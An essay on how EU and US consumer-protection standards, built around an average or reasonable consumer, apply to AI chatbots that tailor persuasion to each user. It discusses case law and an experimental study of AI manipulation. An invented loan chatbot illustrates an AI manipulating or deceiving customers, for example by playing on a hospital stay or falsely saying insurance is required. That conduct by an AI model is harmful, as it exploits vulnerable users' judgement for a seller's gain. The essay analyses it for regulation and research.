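# The Average-Consumer Standard and AI That Tailors Influence to Each Person

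## Judging influence by its effect on a typical person

Courts in the European Union use the average-consumer standard to decide whether a trader has dealt unfairly with consumers. Judges ask how a sales practice would affect a hypothetical consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, rather than how it affected the customer who complained. American law has a close counterpart in the "reasonable consumer". Researchers who test whether AI systems can change people's minds similarly report how far a group of people moved on average. These are all population-level standards, which judge influence by its effect on a typical person or its average effect on a group. They suit messages that reach many people in the same form, but AI systems can now write a different message for each recipient.

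Suppose a shopping chatbot arranges credit for purchases and offers optional illness insurance with each loan. A customer who has mentioned a recent hospital stay reads two sentences about families left with debts. Another, typing in a hurry, gets the loan and the policy in one summary with one button beneath it. A third, who has been comparing prices all afternoon, sees the premium as a cost per day. Thousands of other customers each get a different version.

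The chatbot is invented, but the sale is based on a real case. Emiliou (2024), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, set out the facts in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*. Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against events unrelated to the loan. Borrowers did not have to take the insurance, but they signed both contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority concluded that the bank was in effect making customers buy the policy, and fined it 4.7 million euros. When the bank's appeal reached the Court of Justice, the judges held that such a joint offer is not unfair in all circumstances, according to the case digest in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). Someone therefore has to work out how the offer affects the people who receive it.

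Compass Banca's borrowers were offered much the same arrangement, so a judge can manageably ask what a typical borrower would have made of it. But no typical borrower receives the chatbot's pitch to the customer just out of hospital. How can a court or a researcher use a verdict about a typical person to draw conclusions about someone who received a message made for them alone?

### Why courts imagine a typical consumer

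The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), formally *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), protects real consumers but uses an imagined average consumer as its benchmark, partly because of the EU's single market. Its drafters wanted uniform rules and legal certainty across the member states. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, their note on the ruling, that a shared benchmark lets judges in different countries assess a practice under the same conditions. Emiliou quotes another Advocate General, who described the average consumer as a legal fiction that serves to "reduce to a common denominator situations which are very varied". The fiction came out of disputes in which the Court had to weigh the risk of misleading shoppers against the free movement of goods. If each country had been free to ban whatever its least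 attentive shopper might misread, many lawful products could not have been sold across borders.

Mocanu and Sibony (2023), in *EU consumer law meets digital twins*, note that courts in different member states seem to picture the average consumer very differently, probably more because of legal tradition than because of any difference between shoppers.

Traders also need to know whether an advertisement is lawful before it runs. If liability depended on each reader's private reaction, they would have no standard to check a draft against. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission hoped to provide "a greater sense of certainty" about how it would apply the concept (FTC, 1983). Judging by a typical consumer can also save money in court. The test under the UCPD is expressly not statistical, so a judge can decide how the typical consumer would react without commissioning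 a survey. Mocanu and Sibony point out that experts often cost too much for the sums at stake in a consumer dispute, and that a claimant who loses may have to pay for them.

Lawmakers also want to limit how much protection they give. The FTC illustrated this with an example from one of its own 1963 decisions. An American bakery may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark, because an advertiser is not responsible for every misconception among an unrepresentative few. The European Commission's guidance similarly leaves out only the very credulous, naive or cursory consumer, on the ground that protecting such a person would be disproportionate and would hinder trade. Emiliou calls this threshold quite low and argues that the average consumer need not be perfectly rational, so people buying under emotional stress, or in a field too complex for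 them, may also count as typical.

Still, some people will always be more credulous than the standard assumes, and the law allows their losses to keep the rule workable. That tradeoff seems reasonable while a trader addresses everyone at once and cannot tell who these people are, but less so once the trader can identify them.

Both legal systems make some allowance for practices aimed at particular groups. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the UCPD. The proposal, which is not yet law, would re-enact the directive's substance, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

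### Why experimenters report averages

Judges choose to reason about a typical person, but experimenters have less choice. They would most like to know the pitch's individual effect on the customer just out of hospital, which is the difference between what the customer did after reading it and what the same customer would have done without it. Once the customer has read the pitch, nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise.

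Asking people for their opinion before and after a message does not show how much the message changed each person's opinion. Someone who moves from 50 to 58 on a hundred-point scale may have done so because of the message, because they thought about the question a second time, or because they were careless with the slider.

Random assignment avoids the problem for groups. If researchers randomly choose who receives a message, the recipients and non-recipients will be similar apart from chance differences, even in traits that nobody measured. The non-recipients' behavior can therefore be used to estimate what the recipients would have done without the message. The difference between the two groups' outcomes estimates the average effect, which is the mean of the individual effects over everyone in the study.

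*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, applies this method to AI in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants first rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that was covertly arguing for one side, while the control group turned over cards of fixed information. Afterwards everyone gave a final rating and faced two further choices, one of them involving real money. The cards were also slanted, so the experiments compared a persuasive conversation with one-sided written information rather than with no influence at all. Any test of this kind compares a message with something else in its place, and the effect can look large or small depending on what that is.

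An average effect can hide large differences between people. Suppose a study finds that a chatbot moved opinion by three points on average. Every participant may have moved three points, or one in ten may have moved thirty while the rest did not move at all, or half may have moved thirteen points towards the chatbot's view while the other half, irritated, moved seven points away. The mean is the same in each case, but these are very different findings for anyone worried about manipulation. Researchers can split their sample by age or by trust in AI, and a difference between the subgroups would be informative, but each subgroup's result is still an average.

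Lawyers and experimenters often use the word "average" for different things. The law's average consumer is a normative figure, whom judges can make more or less attentive as they think right. An experimenter's average is a quantity estimated from data. A judge could therefore think a practice would mislead the average consumer even if it barely changed the mean in an experiment. A practice could also change the mean a lot by giving people good information.

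### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Because of that last possibility, the size of an effect cannot settle whether the influence was wrong. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh both, from manipulation, which bypasses or impairs their ability to reason. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes someone to believe something false.

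In the loan insurance example, a chatbot that states the premium, lists the exclusions and explains that the loan is available without the policy is using rational persuasion, even if the aim is to sell the policy. If it tells the customer that the lender requires the policy, that is deception. If it says nothing false but keeps bringing up the hospital stay until the customer is too frightened to think about the price, that is manipulation without deception. The button that accepts the loan and policy together is harder to classify. It contains no false statement, but a hurried customer may well believe that the loan requires the policy, and this is deception in the sense used here only if someone intended that belief.

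The FTC considers whether a practice is likely to mislead, so it can find a claim deceptive without proof that the claim misled anyone. EU law also has a test of material distortion, under which a practice must impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby cause the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's capacity to deliberate, but it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is against that person's interests. They measure process harm by counting manipulative cues in the chatbot's text, and use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They call this second measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, since a participant who changed their mind may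 have been responding to the good arguments in the conversation and not to the tricks. Many other experiments on AI influence also measure persuasion in this broad sense, so a large effect in one of them is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

### Three degrees of tailoring

Tailoring means choosing or writing a message for one person, using data about them or what they say in the conversation. It is not manipulation in itself. If a chatbot learns that a customer is self-employed and explains how the policy treats self-employed people, it has improved its message by tailoring it. Mocanu and Sibony treat it as agreed that personalisation is not intrinsically harmful, since many people welcome recommendations that fit their interests. The number of people who receive the same message matters here because it determines whether the message has a typical recipient at all.

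The coarsest tailoring is by segment. An advertiser divides the public into groups, such as new parents or people who have recently searched for loans, and writes one version of an ad for each. Marketers did this long before AI, but AI lets them quickly produce more versions for narrower groups. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Lauren Willis warns that a business can now divide consumers up, "deceiving all these little groups in slightly different ways". Each version is still written for a group, so a judge can picture an ordinary new parent, and a researcher can recruit several hundred of them.

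A finer form of tailoring uses a personal profile, a file of recorded facts and statistical guesses about one individual. People leave much of this data behind without noticing, through logins, cookies and the logs of sites they visit. Mocanu and Sibony list purchases, friendships, health and physical movements among the things a profile may cover, along with facial expression, tone of voice and typing rhythm in some systems. Software looks for patterns in the data and predicts what the person is likely to want. One type, the persuasion profile, also estimates which techniques of influence are likely to work best on that person. For one person that might be a deadline, and for another the example of other buyers.

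Mocanu and Sibony call such a file a "digital twin", but add that the twins are not identical. For example, people who move to another country often keep seeing advertisements for shops in the old one. The trader also still relies on averages, because a profile's predictions come largely from patterns among other people who share some of the customer's recorded traits. A persuasion profile that marks someone as responsive to deadlines is therefore usually a guess from the behaviour of similar customers. Like a court, the trader has not observed the effect on the individual, but the trader's guess is more detailed than any court's will be, and the trader has a commercial reason to keep refining it.

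A language model, the type of AI system behind current chatbots, can use a customer's profile without special training. It produces a reply by continuing the text it has been given. The trader can put the profile in that text, among instructions that the customer normally does not see, for example, that the customer is 34, has two children, compares prices and tends to act on deadlines. The reply will then tend to fit that description, just as the reply to a question in French tends to be in French. Alternatively, the trader can have the model write twenty versions in advance and use a separate program to pick the one with the best predicted response. Akbulut and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that experiments have so far given conflicting results on how much such tailoring adds to persuasion.

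A model can adapt to a customer during a conversation without having a file on them. Everything the customer types becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next reply. If the customer says that the premium seems high, or mentions that a brother has just lost his job, the next message can address that. Because the pitch depends on what the customer says, a lawyer cannot read it through beforehand. The trader can settle only the choice of model and its instructions in advance.

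The same is true in the laboratory. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, each conversation ran to at least five exchanges, and the researchers controlled the model's instructions but not the words participants read. One set of instructions gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues to pursue it. Another gave it the same goal without telling it to use those cues, and told it not to deceive. The average effect for either group is therefore the effect of a set of instructions, carried out differently in every conversation, rather than of any message a participant saw. A regulator looking into the loan chatbot would likewise be examining instructions that no customer read and a very large number of conversations, each with a single customer.

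## How EU law applies the average-consumer test

An EU regulator investigating the loan chatbot would have to apply a test that judges first worked out for labels on packaged goods.

### From free trade to consumer protection

Under the EU's free-movement rules, a member state needs a justification for keeping out another state's goods, and preventing deception can be one. The ban must also be proportionate, so a court has to decide whether shoppers need it, which depends on how careful the court assumes they are. For example, a ban on a label that only careless readers would misunderstand is necessary if the court assumes that shoppers are careless. If the court instead assumes that they read labels with ordinary care, they don't need the ban, and the court can strike it down as a barrier to trade.

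The Court of Justice assumes a more careful consumer than German courts did. Hinrichs and De Hert trace this choice to *Cassis de Dijon* in 1979, where the Court preferred giving consumers information to prohibiting commercial practices. Luzak (2020), in *The Steady Creep of an Average*, cites *Clinique* (1994) and *Mars* (1995) among the judgments behind the later average-consumer formula. Duivenvoorde (2013) writes in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* that the Court was mainly targeting Germany, whose courts commonly judged advertising from the viewpoint of a superficial and generally uncritical consumer. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, an article giving a German view, also rejects the German courts' "helpless, debilitated, immature creature" and finds the European Court's sensible, attentive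 buyer more realistic. Mocanu and Sibony, by contrast, call that buyer "heroic" and say the Court arguably promoted free movement at the expense of realism about how people behave.

The Court accepted that a state could still ban a cosmetic with "lifting" in its name if the name misled the average consumer about the product's characteristics. The legal research service Lexploria reproduces the case.

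The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide GmbH, Rudolf Tusky and Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998). A German company sold eggs in packs marked "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs", with a slip inside praising the feed's effect on their quality. The company said the six cereals made up 60% of the feed. The local food office told the company to remove the description and the slip, and the company's director was fined. A German appeal court agreed that the packs were misleading, since a significant proportion of consumers would wrongly conclude that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special characteristics. The company objected that the court had no expert opinion to prove that consumers would be misled.

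Germany's Federal Administrative Court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to find out what real buyers expected, by survey if necessary, or could apply an objective idea of the buyer. It also asked whether, if real expectations counted, judges should consider those of informed or casual consumers, and whether a percentage could decide the question.

The Court of Justice told national judges to consider the expectations that a statement would presumably create in an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". It had decided earlier cases without commissioning a poll or an expert report, and it thought national courts could generally do the same. A court that had particular difficulty deciding could still order a survey under its national law, but it would then have to choose what share of consumers had to be misled to justify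 a ban.

In 2005 the EU's legislators put this formula in recital 18 of the UCPD, one of the numbered explanations that precede a directive's binding articles. The Court had developed the standard to limit what states could forbid, and under the directive judges also use it to decide what traders may do. As Emiliou notes, the directive fully harmonises the field, so member states may not adopt stricter rules even to protect consumers better. A government that thinks the standard assumes an unrealistically alert consumer therefore cannot, in most sectors, legislate for a less attentive one.

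### What the trader did and whom it reached

*Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the Court of Justice's judgment in the Italian loan case, sets out the directive's scheme. An investigation starts with the trader's conduct. The directive defines a commercial practice as any act, omission, conduct or communication directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, so the chatbot's messages would count.

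The regulator can check the practice against Annex I, a closed list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A trader may not, for example, falsely tell people that they have won a prize, or tell a customer that the trader's job depends on the sale. The regulator does not have to consider how a consumer would react to a listed practice.

Every other practice needs a case-by-case assessment. It may be misleading because it contains false information, or because its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each statement is correct. Traders can also mislead by leaving out material information, or by giving it unclearly or too late. A practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. Judges consider, among other things, whether the trader knowingly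 exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, as the chatbot might if it kept mentioning a customer's stay in hospital. A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive can still breach the general prohibition in Article 5(2) if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' behaviour.

The judge also needs to know the audience. The average consumer in Article 5(2) is the one whom a commercial practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed". The Court had already taken this approach in 1992, when it told a national judge to bear in mind the consumers to whom the advertising was addressed. In that case, a dealer had advertised imported cars as new although they had been registered before import.

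### Three yardsticks

If a practice addresses the general public, the judge uses the average consumer. If the trader directs it at a particular group, the judge applies the target-group test in Article 5(2), which uses "the average member of the group" instead. Recital 18 gives children as the example. Duivenvoorde explains that when a toy company advertises between children's television programmes, the judge should take the viewpoint of the children, who may be less critical than adults and less aware of how advertising works. The judge therefore assesses the advertisement more strictly than if it addressed the general public. Duivenvoorde finds it unclear what should happen when the audience is mixed, or when an advertisement reaches everyone but is designed for one group.

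The vulnerable-group test in Article 5(3) covers practices likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers" whose members are especially susceptible to the practice, or to what the trader is selling, because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader must also have been able to foresee the effect. Recital 19 repeats these conditions, with the aim of adequately protecting such consumers. If the conditions are met, the judge takes the perspective of the average member of the vulnerable group. The original proposal had no such provision. Legislators added it after the EU's Economic and Social Committee warned that the average-consumer standard would deprive the directive of its protective nature, a concern the European Parliament shared.

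The target-group test depends on whom the trader targets, while the vulnerable-group test depends on whom the practice affects. As Ondrejová (2025) points out in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, a trader can therefore be liable for misleading confused elderly customers even if it never meant to reach them. The list of causes of vulnerability in Article 5(3) is not exhaustive. Ondrejová also discusses vulnerability caused by a person's situation, such as a language barrier, a lack of digital skills or acute distress.

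The conditions of Article 5(3) are hard to apply. Ondrejová doubts that any vulnerable group is "clearly" identifiable, since no one can say exactly when old age begins. She also asks whether a chocolate advertisement with cartoon characters addresses children or anyone who likes chocolate. The word "only" is another problem because, read literally, it might deny frail older people extra protection from a practice that also misleads some healthy adults. Duivenvoorde thinks lawmakers are unlikely to have meant that, but sees a wider danger that Article 5(3) will cover practically everything or practically nothing. Almost any mass advertisement misleads someone credulous, so a broad reading would force traders to make all of them "idiot proof". A strict reading leaves very few cases, and Duivenvoorde struggles to find a clear one that the target-group test would not already cover.

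Both group tests still rely on an imagined person, the average member of the group. A court protecting older consumers considers the average older consumer, so someone unusually trusting for their age gets little extra protection. The law also assumes that vulnerable people are capable of ordinary scepticism. In Ondrejová's example from the case law, even they should not take the slogan "eat your apples" to mean that they will never have to see a doctor.

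### What material distortion requires

After choosing the benchmark consumer, the judge asks whether the practice materially distorts that consumer's behaviour. Under Article 2(e), the practice must "appreciably impair" the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby change what they decide. The decision can be about whether to buy, pay, keep a product or exercise a contractual right, and deciding to do nothing also counts. Misleading and aggressive practices have their own versions of this requirement. For an aggressive practice, the judge asks whether it significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice.

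A regulator can act against a practice that is likely to distort customers' behaviour before anyone loses money, although Ondrejová notes that a negligible effect is not enough. The directive protects people's "ability" to make an informed decision, a word Emiliou stresses. A trader cannot defend an unfair practice by arguing that its customers would have chosen badly anyway.

Whether a practice materially distorts behaviour depends on what the consumer would have done without it. Experimenters answer this kind of question with a control group, but judges have to answer it for the average consumer, who is hypothetical.

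Recital 18 states that the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test" and tells courts to use their own judgement about the consumer's typical reaction. Ondrejová describes the average consumer's level of attention as a question of law, for judges rather than experts to decide. In 2015 the Regional Court in Prague concluded that because the average consumer is not a real person, no one can directly prove that a practice influenced them, and no one may demand such proof. The judge instead infers the influence from the form of the practice and from common knowledge about consumers in that place and trade. Evidence that the practice influenced actual customers can support the inference but is not required.

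The test is therefore normative, because it partly concerns how people ought to behave and how much help the law owes them when they do not. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on *Compass Banca*, goes further and argues that the judge ultimately decides how much protection consumers should have, so neither behavioural science nor AI could replace that decision. This argument is convincing on how much care to expect from a borrower, but less so on causation. Whether careful borrowers buy more insurance when the loan and insurance contracts are presented together is a factual question, and a judge relying on common sense could get it wrong.

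### Compass Banca

The Italian loan case required the Court to decide how far the average-consumer test can take account of psychology. Compass Banca had its borrowers sign for the loan and the optional insurance together. After the competition authority opened an investigation in September 2018, the bank proposed to let every customer cancel the policy without affecting the loan. The authority also wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, arguing that this was disproportionate and would not bind all its competitors. In March 2019 it offered instead to contact customers a week after they signed, when they would already be insured, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay the premium for that week.

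The authority rejected the offer. On 27 November 2019 it found that the bank had forcibly combined the loan and the insurance, classified this as an aggressive practice, and imposed the fine of 4.7 million euros. A regional court dismissed the bank's challenge in 2021. The bank appealed to Italy's Council of State, which referred five questions to the Court of Justice.

The Council of State first asked whether the average consumer was "homo economicus", the perfectly rational actor of neoclassical economic theory, who gathers all relevant information and makes the best choice. Behavioural economists had shown that people's rationality is "bounded", meaning that they take in only part of the information available and that their preferences can change with the way a trader presents an offer. This second effect, called framing, might have led borrowers in this case to believe they could not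 have the loan without the policy. The Council of State suggested that such findings called for stronger protection.

Emiliou, advising the Court, replied that neither the Court's case law nor the directive had ever mentioned homo economicus, and that "reasonably" observant does not mean "perfectly" observant. He rejected the bank's argument that, because Article 5(3) protects vulnerable groups separately, everyone else must count as rational. In his view, a law can give some people extra protection without assuming that the rest are invulnerable. He added that if consumers always acted rationally, a directive against distorting their behaviour would have been unnecessary.

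In its judgment of 14 November 2024, the Court of Justice restated the question without mentioning homo economicus, asking whether the definition of the average consumer must allow for constraints on decision-making, such as cognitive biases. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer has the general knowledge one can presume in anyone, given social, cultural and linguistic factors, but not the details of a particular deal, which the trader must provide. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases, provided those biases are likely to affect such a person. The Court cited its earlier rulings that attention varies with the type of product, and that average consumers in some fields lack the technical knowledge to choose fully rationally.

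But the judges also held that the mere risk of a bias does not prove material distortion. A court must find it "duly established", on the facts of the case, that the practice would affect the consent of a reasonably informed, observant and circumspect person strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour.

The authority had described the practice as a forced combination of contracts, but the Court considered a milder one, the simultaneous presentation of two offers with no time for reflection between the signatures. Annex I does not list this practice, so it is not unfair in all circumstances. Nor is it aggressive in itself, because presenting the offers together does not necessarily put pressure on anyone, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Emiliou had been readier to treat framing as a means of undue influence. The Court instead suggested that the practice might be misleading,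 because the offers could have made borrowers think they needed the insurance to get the loan, particularly as the policy covered events, such as illness, that might stop them repaying it. The bank maintained that it had properly told customers the insurance was separate. The Court left the Council of State to decide whether the practice was misleading, aggressive or neither.

According to *Who is the average consumer?*, the Court ruled out a general obligation, imposed in advance, to give consumers a cooling-off period. But it allowed an authority to order one, such as the authority's seven-day interval, after finding a trader's practice unfair, unless a less intrusive measure would work equally well.

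### A looser test or the same one?

Commentators disagree about how much *Compass Banca* changed. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a "very cautious" adaptation. Earlier judgments had acknowledged consumers' limits in particular areas, such as trade marks and food labels. *Compass Banca* recognises more generally that biases can distort behaviour, and courts and authorities now have to take them into account. Hinrichs and De Hert expect this to matter most online, where traders often exploit biases through manipulative design. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves of the judgment and partly criticises it, and reads it as allowing courts to change how they construct the average consumer.

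The Court mentioned cognitive biases only as an example of the constraints that can impair a consumer's decisions. *Who is the average consumer?* notes that the circumstances before the Court also included borrowers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time for accepting the offer. A judge can consider all of these without a theory of how the mind works.

On the other reading, the Court did not change the standard by acknowledging that consumers have biases, because it had never committed itself to a perfectly rational consumer. The words "duly established" also set a high bar, according to the commentary. Hinrichs and De Hert likewise consider the threshold rather high. They observe that the Court did not respond to the suggestion that modern markets call for more protection, or ask whether everyone might be vulnerable, not only certain groups.

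The second reading is closer to what the Court decided. The ruling lets consumer authorities make more kinds of arguments, since a trader can no longer dismiss evidence of bias by pointing to the definition of the average consumer. The authority must still show much the same things as before, and Emiliou is clear that it still bears the burden of proof. The practical effect will depend on what courts accept as duly establishing a distortion, which is harder to predict if each customer receives a different message.

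Hinrichs and De Hert think national courts will probably diverge. The Italian authority relied on a widespread perception among borrowers that the loan and the insurance were inseparable. One judge might find that perception and the layout of the contracts sufficient. Another, citing the same paragraph of the ruling, might want an experiment comparing borrowers who signed both contracts at once with borrowers who signed them a week apart.

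## How US law applies the reasonable-consumer test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a much shorter text than the EU's directive, outlaws unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to work out case by case what counts as deception. In October 1983 it drew those cases together in a letter to Congressman John Dingell, which lawyers call the Deception Statement. Two commissioners dissented. Under the statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

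### What makes a practice deceptive

To prove deception, the FTC must first show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC reads the whole advertisement and may also need outside evidence of how consumers understand it, such as surveys, expert opinion or customers' testimony. Omissions can require evidence too. In 1976 the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked goods on sale in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed native Alaskans had made them by hand.

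Another case from the 1970s resembles the sale of loan insurance by chatbot. Customers of a car dealer, Peacock Buick, signed contracts indicating that they did not need credit life insurance to get financing, so the dealer argued that nobody could have been deceived. The Commission disagreed, because customers testified to oral deception that had led some of them to ignore the warning. The FTC has therefore long been able to act against sales talk delivered to one customer at a time. It helped that the customers could say what they had heard, and that a false statement about whether insurance is compulsory would mislead almost any borrower.

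The FTC next considers whether the consumer's interpretation was reasonable. If a claim has two meanings for reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it.

In an endnote, the FTC explains that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", without giving a percentage. A practice could therefore be deceptive without affecting the typical consumer, which makes the American test somewhat less dependent on a typical person than the EU's average-consumer test. But a minority is a share of some larger group, ordinarily the people who encountered the same claim. If a chatbot words its offer differently for every customer, only one person sees each version. That person is either the whole audience for that version or a tiny fraction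 of all the chatbot's customers, and neither is a minority in the sense the FTC meant.

When a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC judges the practice by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Its examples are children, the elderly, and the terminally ill, the last of whom may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The rule can also reduce protection, since the FTC judges a drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know. The list of groups is open-ended, and the rule covers practices that affect a particular group as well as those directed at one. It therefore covers roughly what EU law divides between the target-group and vulnerable-group tests. Like those tests, it rests on the assumption that a whole group receives the message.

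Finally, the misleading claim or omission must be material. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for implied claims the seller intended to make, and for claims about matters such as health, safety or cost. It treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because consumers who would have chosen differently without the deception have been harmed by it. The materiality requirement resembles the EU's test of material distortion, although an American regulator can often rely on a presumption.

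In one endnote, the FTC comes close to an individual standard by citing a rule from tort law, which lets people sue each other for private wrongs. Under this rule, a fact is material if a reasonable person would think it important, or if the speaker knows that the recipient is likely to, "because of his or her own peculiarities". A trader with a detailed profile of a customer knows a good deal about those peculiarities. But the FTC mentions the rule only in passing, and the rule concerns which facts matter to a person, not what that person could reasonably have believed.

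### How private plaintiffs prove deception

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they rely on state consumer-protection laws, many of which also use a reasonable-consumer test. In California, for example, plaintiffs must show that a significant portion of the public, or of the consumers the seller targeted, could be misled while acting reasonably. A state appeal court set out this test in *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003). Competitors can sue over false advertising under a federal statute, the Lanham Act.

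When an advertisement is not literally false, plaintiffs often commission a survey. A researcher shows the advertisement to likely buyers and asks what they took it to mean. A control group sees a version without the disputed claim. Some people in the control group will still report the misleading message, because they are guessing or already believed it, so the researcher subtracts their share from the share who reported it in the first group.

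Courts have set no fixed threshold for the share of survey respondents who must be misled. In *Firestone* (1973), a federal appeals court thought it would be hard to overturn an FTC finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), another appeals court accepted 15% as enough in a dispute over the name of a heartburn remedy. A seller can therefore lose even if the great majority of respondents understood the advertisement correctly.

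A consumer survey only works if everyone in the test group sees the same advertisement. In Bloomberg Law's article on the reasonable-consumer standard, the consultant Ceren Canal Aruoba predicts that courts will need more survey data as market segments get smaller. Surveys can feasibly test messages aimed at segments, but they are much less informative about a message written for one customer. If several hundred strangers read a chatbot's remarks about one customer's hospital stay, their answers would show how strangers react to a message about someone else.

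Few people will hire a lawyer over an eight-dollar loss, but a hundred thousand people with the same loss can sue together in a class action. These suits depend on a shared message partly because federal courts allow them only if the members' claims raise common questions. In most class actions for money, those questions must also predominate over individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court required a common contention that a court can resolve for every member at once.

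The reasonable-consumer test makes it easier for buyers to sue as a class. If they all bought a bottle with the same label, a court can decide once whether the label would mislead a reasonable buyer, often without asking what each of them believed. A class action is harder to bring when buyers saw different things. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out a class of car buyers, partly because Honda's advertising had been too limited to assume that all of them had seen it. Customers who had each talked to a chatbot would have a weaker case for a class than Honda's buyers did, since the seller's logs would show that no two of them had read the same pitch.

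### The FTC's proposal on personalised pricing

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (19 August 2026) sets out a way of dealing with tailored prices that largely avoids these problems. It concerns businesses that set prices from personal data, for example by estimating how much a customer would pay or whether they are likely to shop around.

The FTC starts from the premise that someone who sees a price on a shelf or product page reasonably expects anyone else shopping there at the same time to see the same price. Shoppers know that prices change with supply and demand or local taxes, but in most markets they do not expect a price based on their own data. A seller who uses such data to set a price should clearly and conspicuously disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. Calling the price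 "specially selected" would not be enough. A retailer would probably satisfy the FTC by explaining that it had estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account, provided that the explanation was accurate and complete.

The FTC has separate theories of deception and unfairness, and for deception it uses the 1983 test, which federal appeals courts have mostly adopted. A seller may deceive shoppers by presenting a personalised price as the price everyone gets, or by saying nothing when they reasonably assume it is. A seller may also mislead them about the basis for the price, for example if they believe they are getting a loyalty discount but are paying more because of data about their income. These deceptions are likely to be material, because shoppers who knew the truth could browse privately, try another shop or decide not to buy.

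The FTC can prove that a practice is unfair without showing that it misled anyone. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. With personalised pricing, the injury may be the higher price, which shoppers can hardly avoid if the seller conceals how it was set. The FTC argues that businesses could deliver any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it. It takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price could still be unfair.

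In one of the FTC's examples, a hotel charges a guest more because it infers from data that the guest is travelling to a funeral. In another, a shop raises the price of a security camera for someone named in court filings as a recent crime victim. Under the EU's vulnerable-group test, a judge would have to decide whether the bereaved traveller belonged to a clearly identifiable group. The FTC would not need to, because this guest, like any other, expected to pay the ordinary price.

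The proposal would do little for the loan chatbot's customers. The FTC accepts that the prices of credit and insurance necessarily depend on the individual, so a borrower could not claim to have expected the same premium as a neighbour. Federal law already requires companies to notify people if a consumer report leads to a higher price, and to give the specific basis. More importantly, the FTC's expectation of a uniform price does not cover the wording of a sales pitch, so it would not help a customer who is frightened into buying the policy at the standard premium.

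Business groups and consumer advocates have both criticised the proposal. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked the FTC to withdraw it for lack of evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). Consumer advocates regard disclosure as insufficient, according to a comment announced in Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026).

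In *Fine Print for Every Price*, Gilman (2026), a former FTC official, disputes the FTC's suggestion that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated, finding no such general result in the research the FTC cites. In one of the cited studies, of a European ride-hailing platform, 62.5% of consumers gained from personalised prices and average prices fell slightly. Average consumer welfare still fell a little, because the platform charged more to the customers least sensitive to price. Since most people gained despite the average loss, it is harder to treat personalised pricing as a single kind of injury.

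The statement would not bind the FTC or the public, and the agency would still have to prove a violation of existing law in each case. In late September 2026, NetChoice asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### What users may reasonably expect of a chatbot

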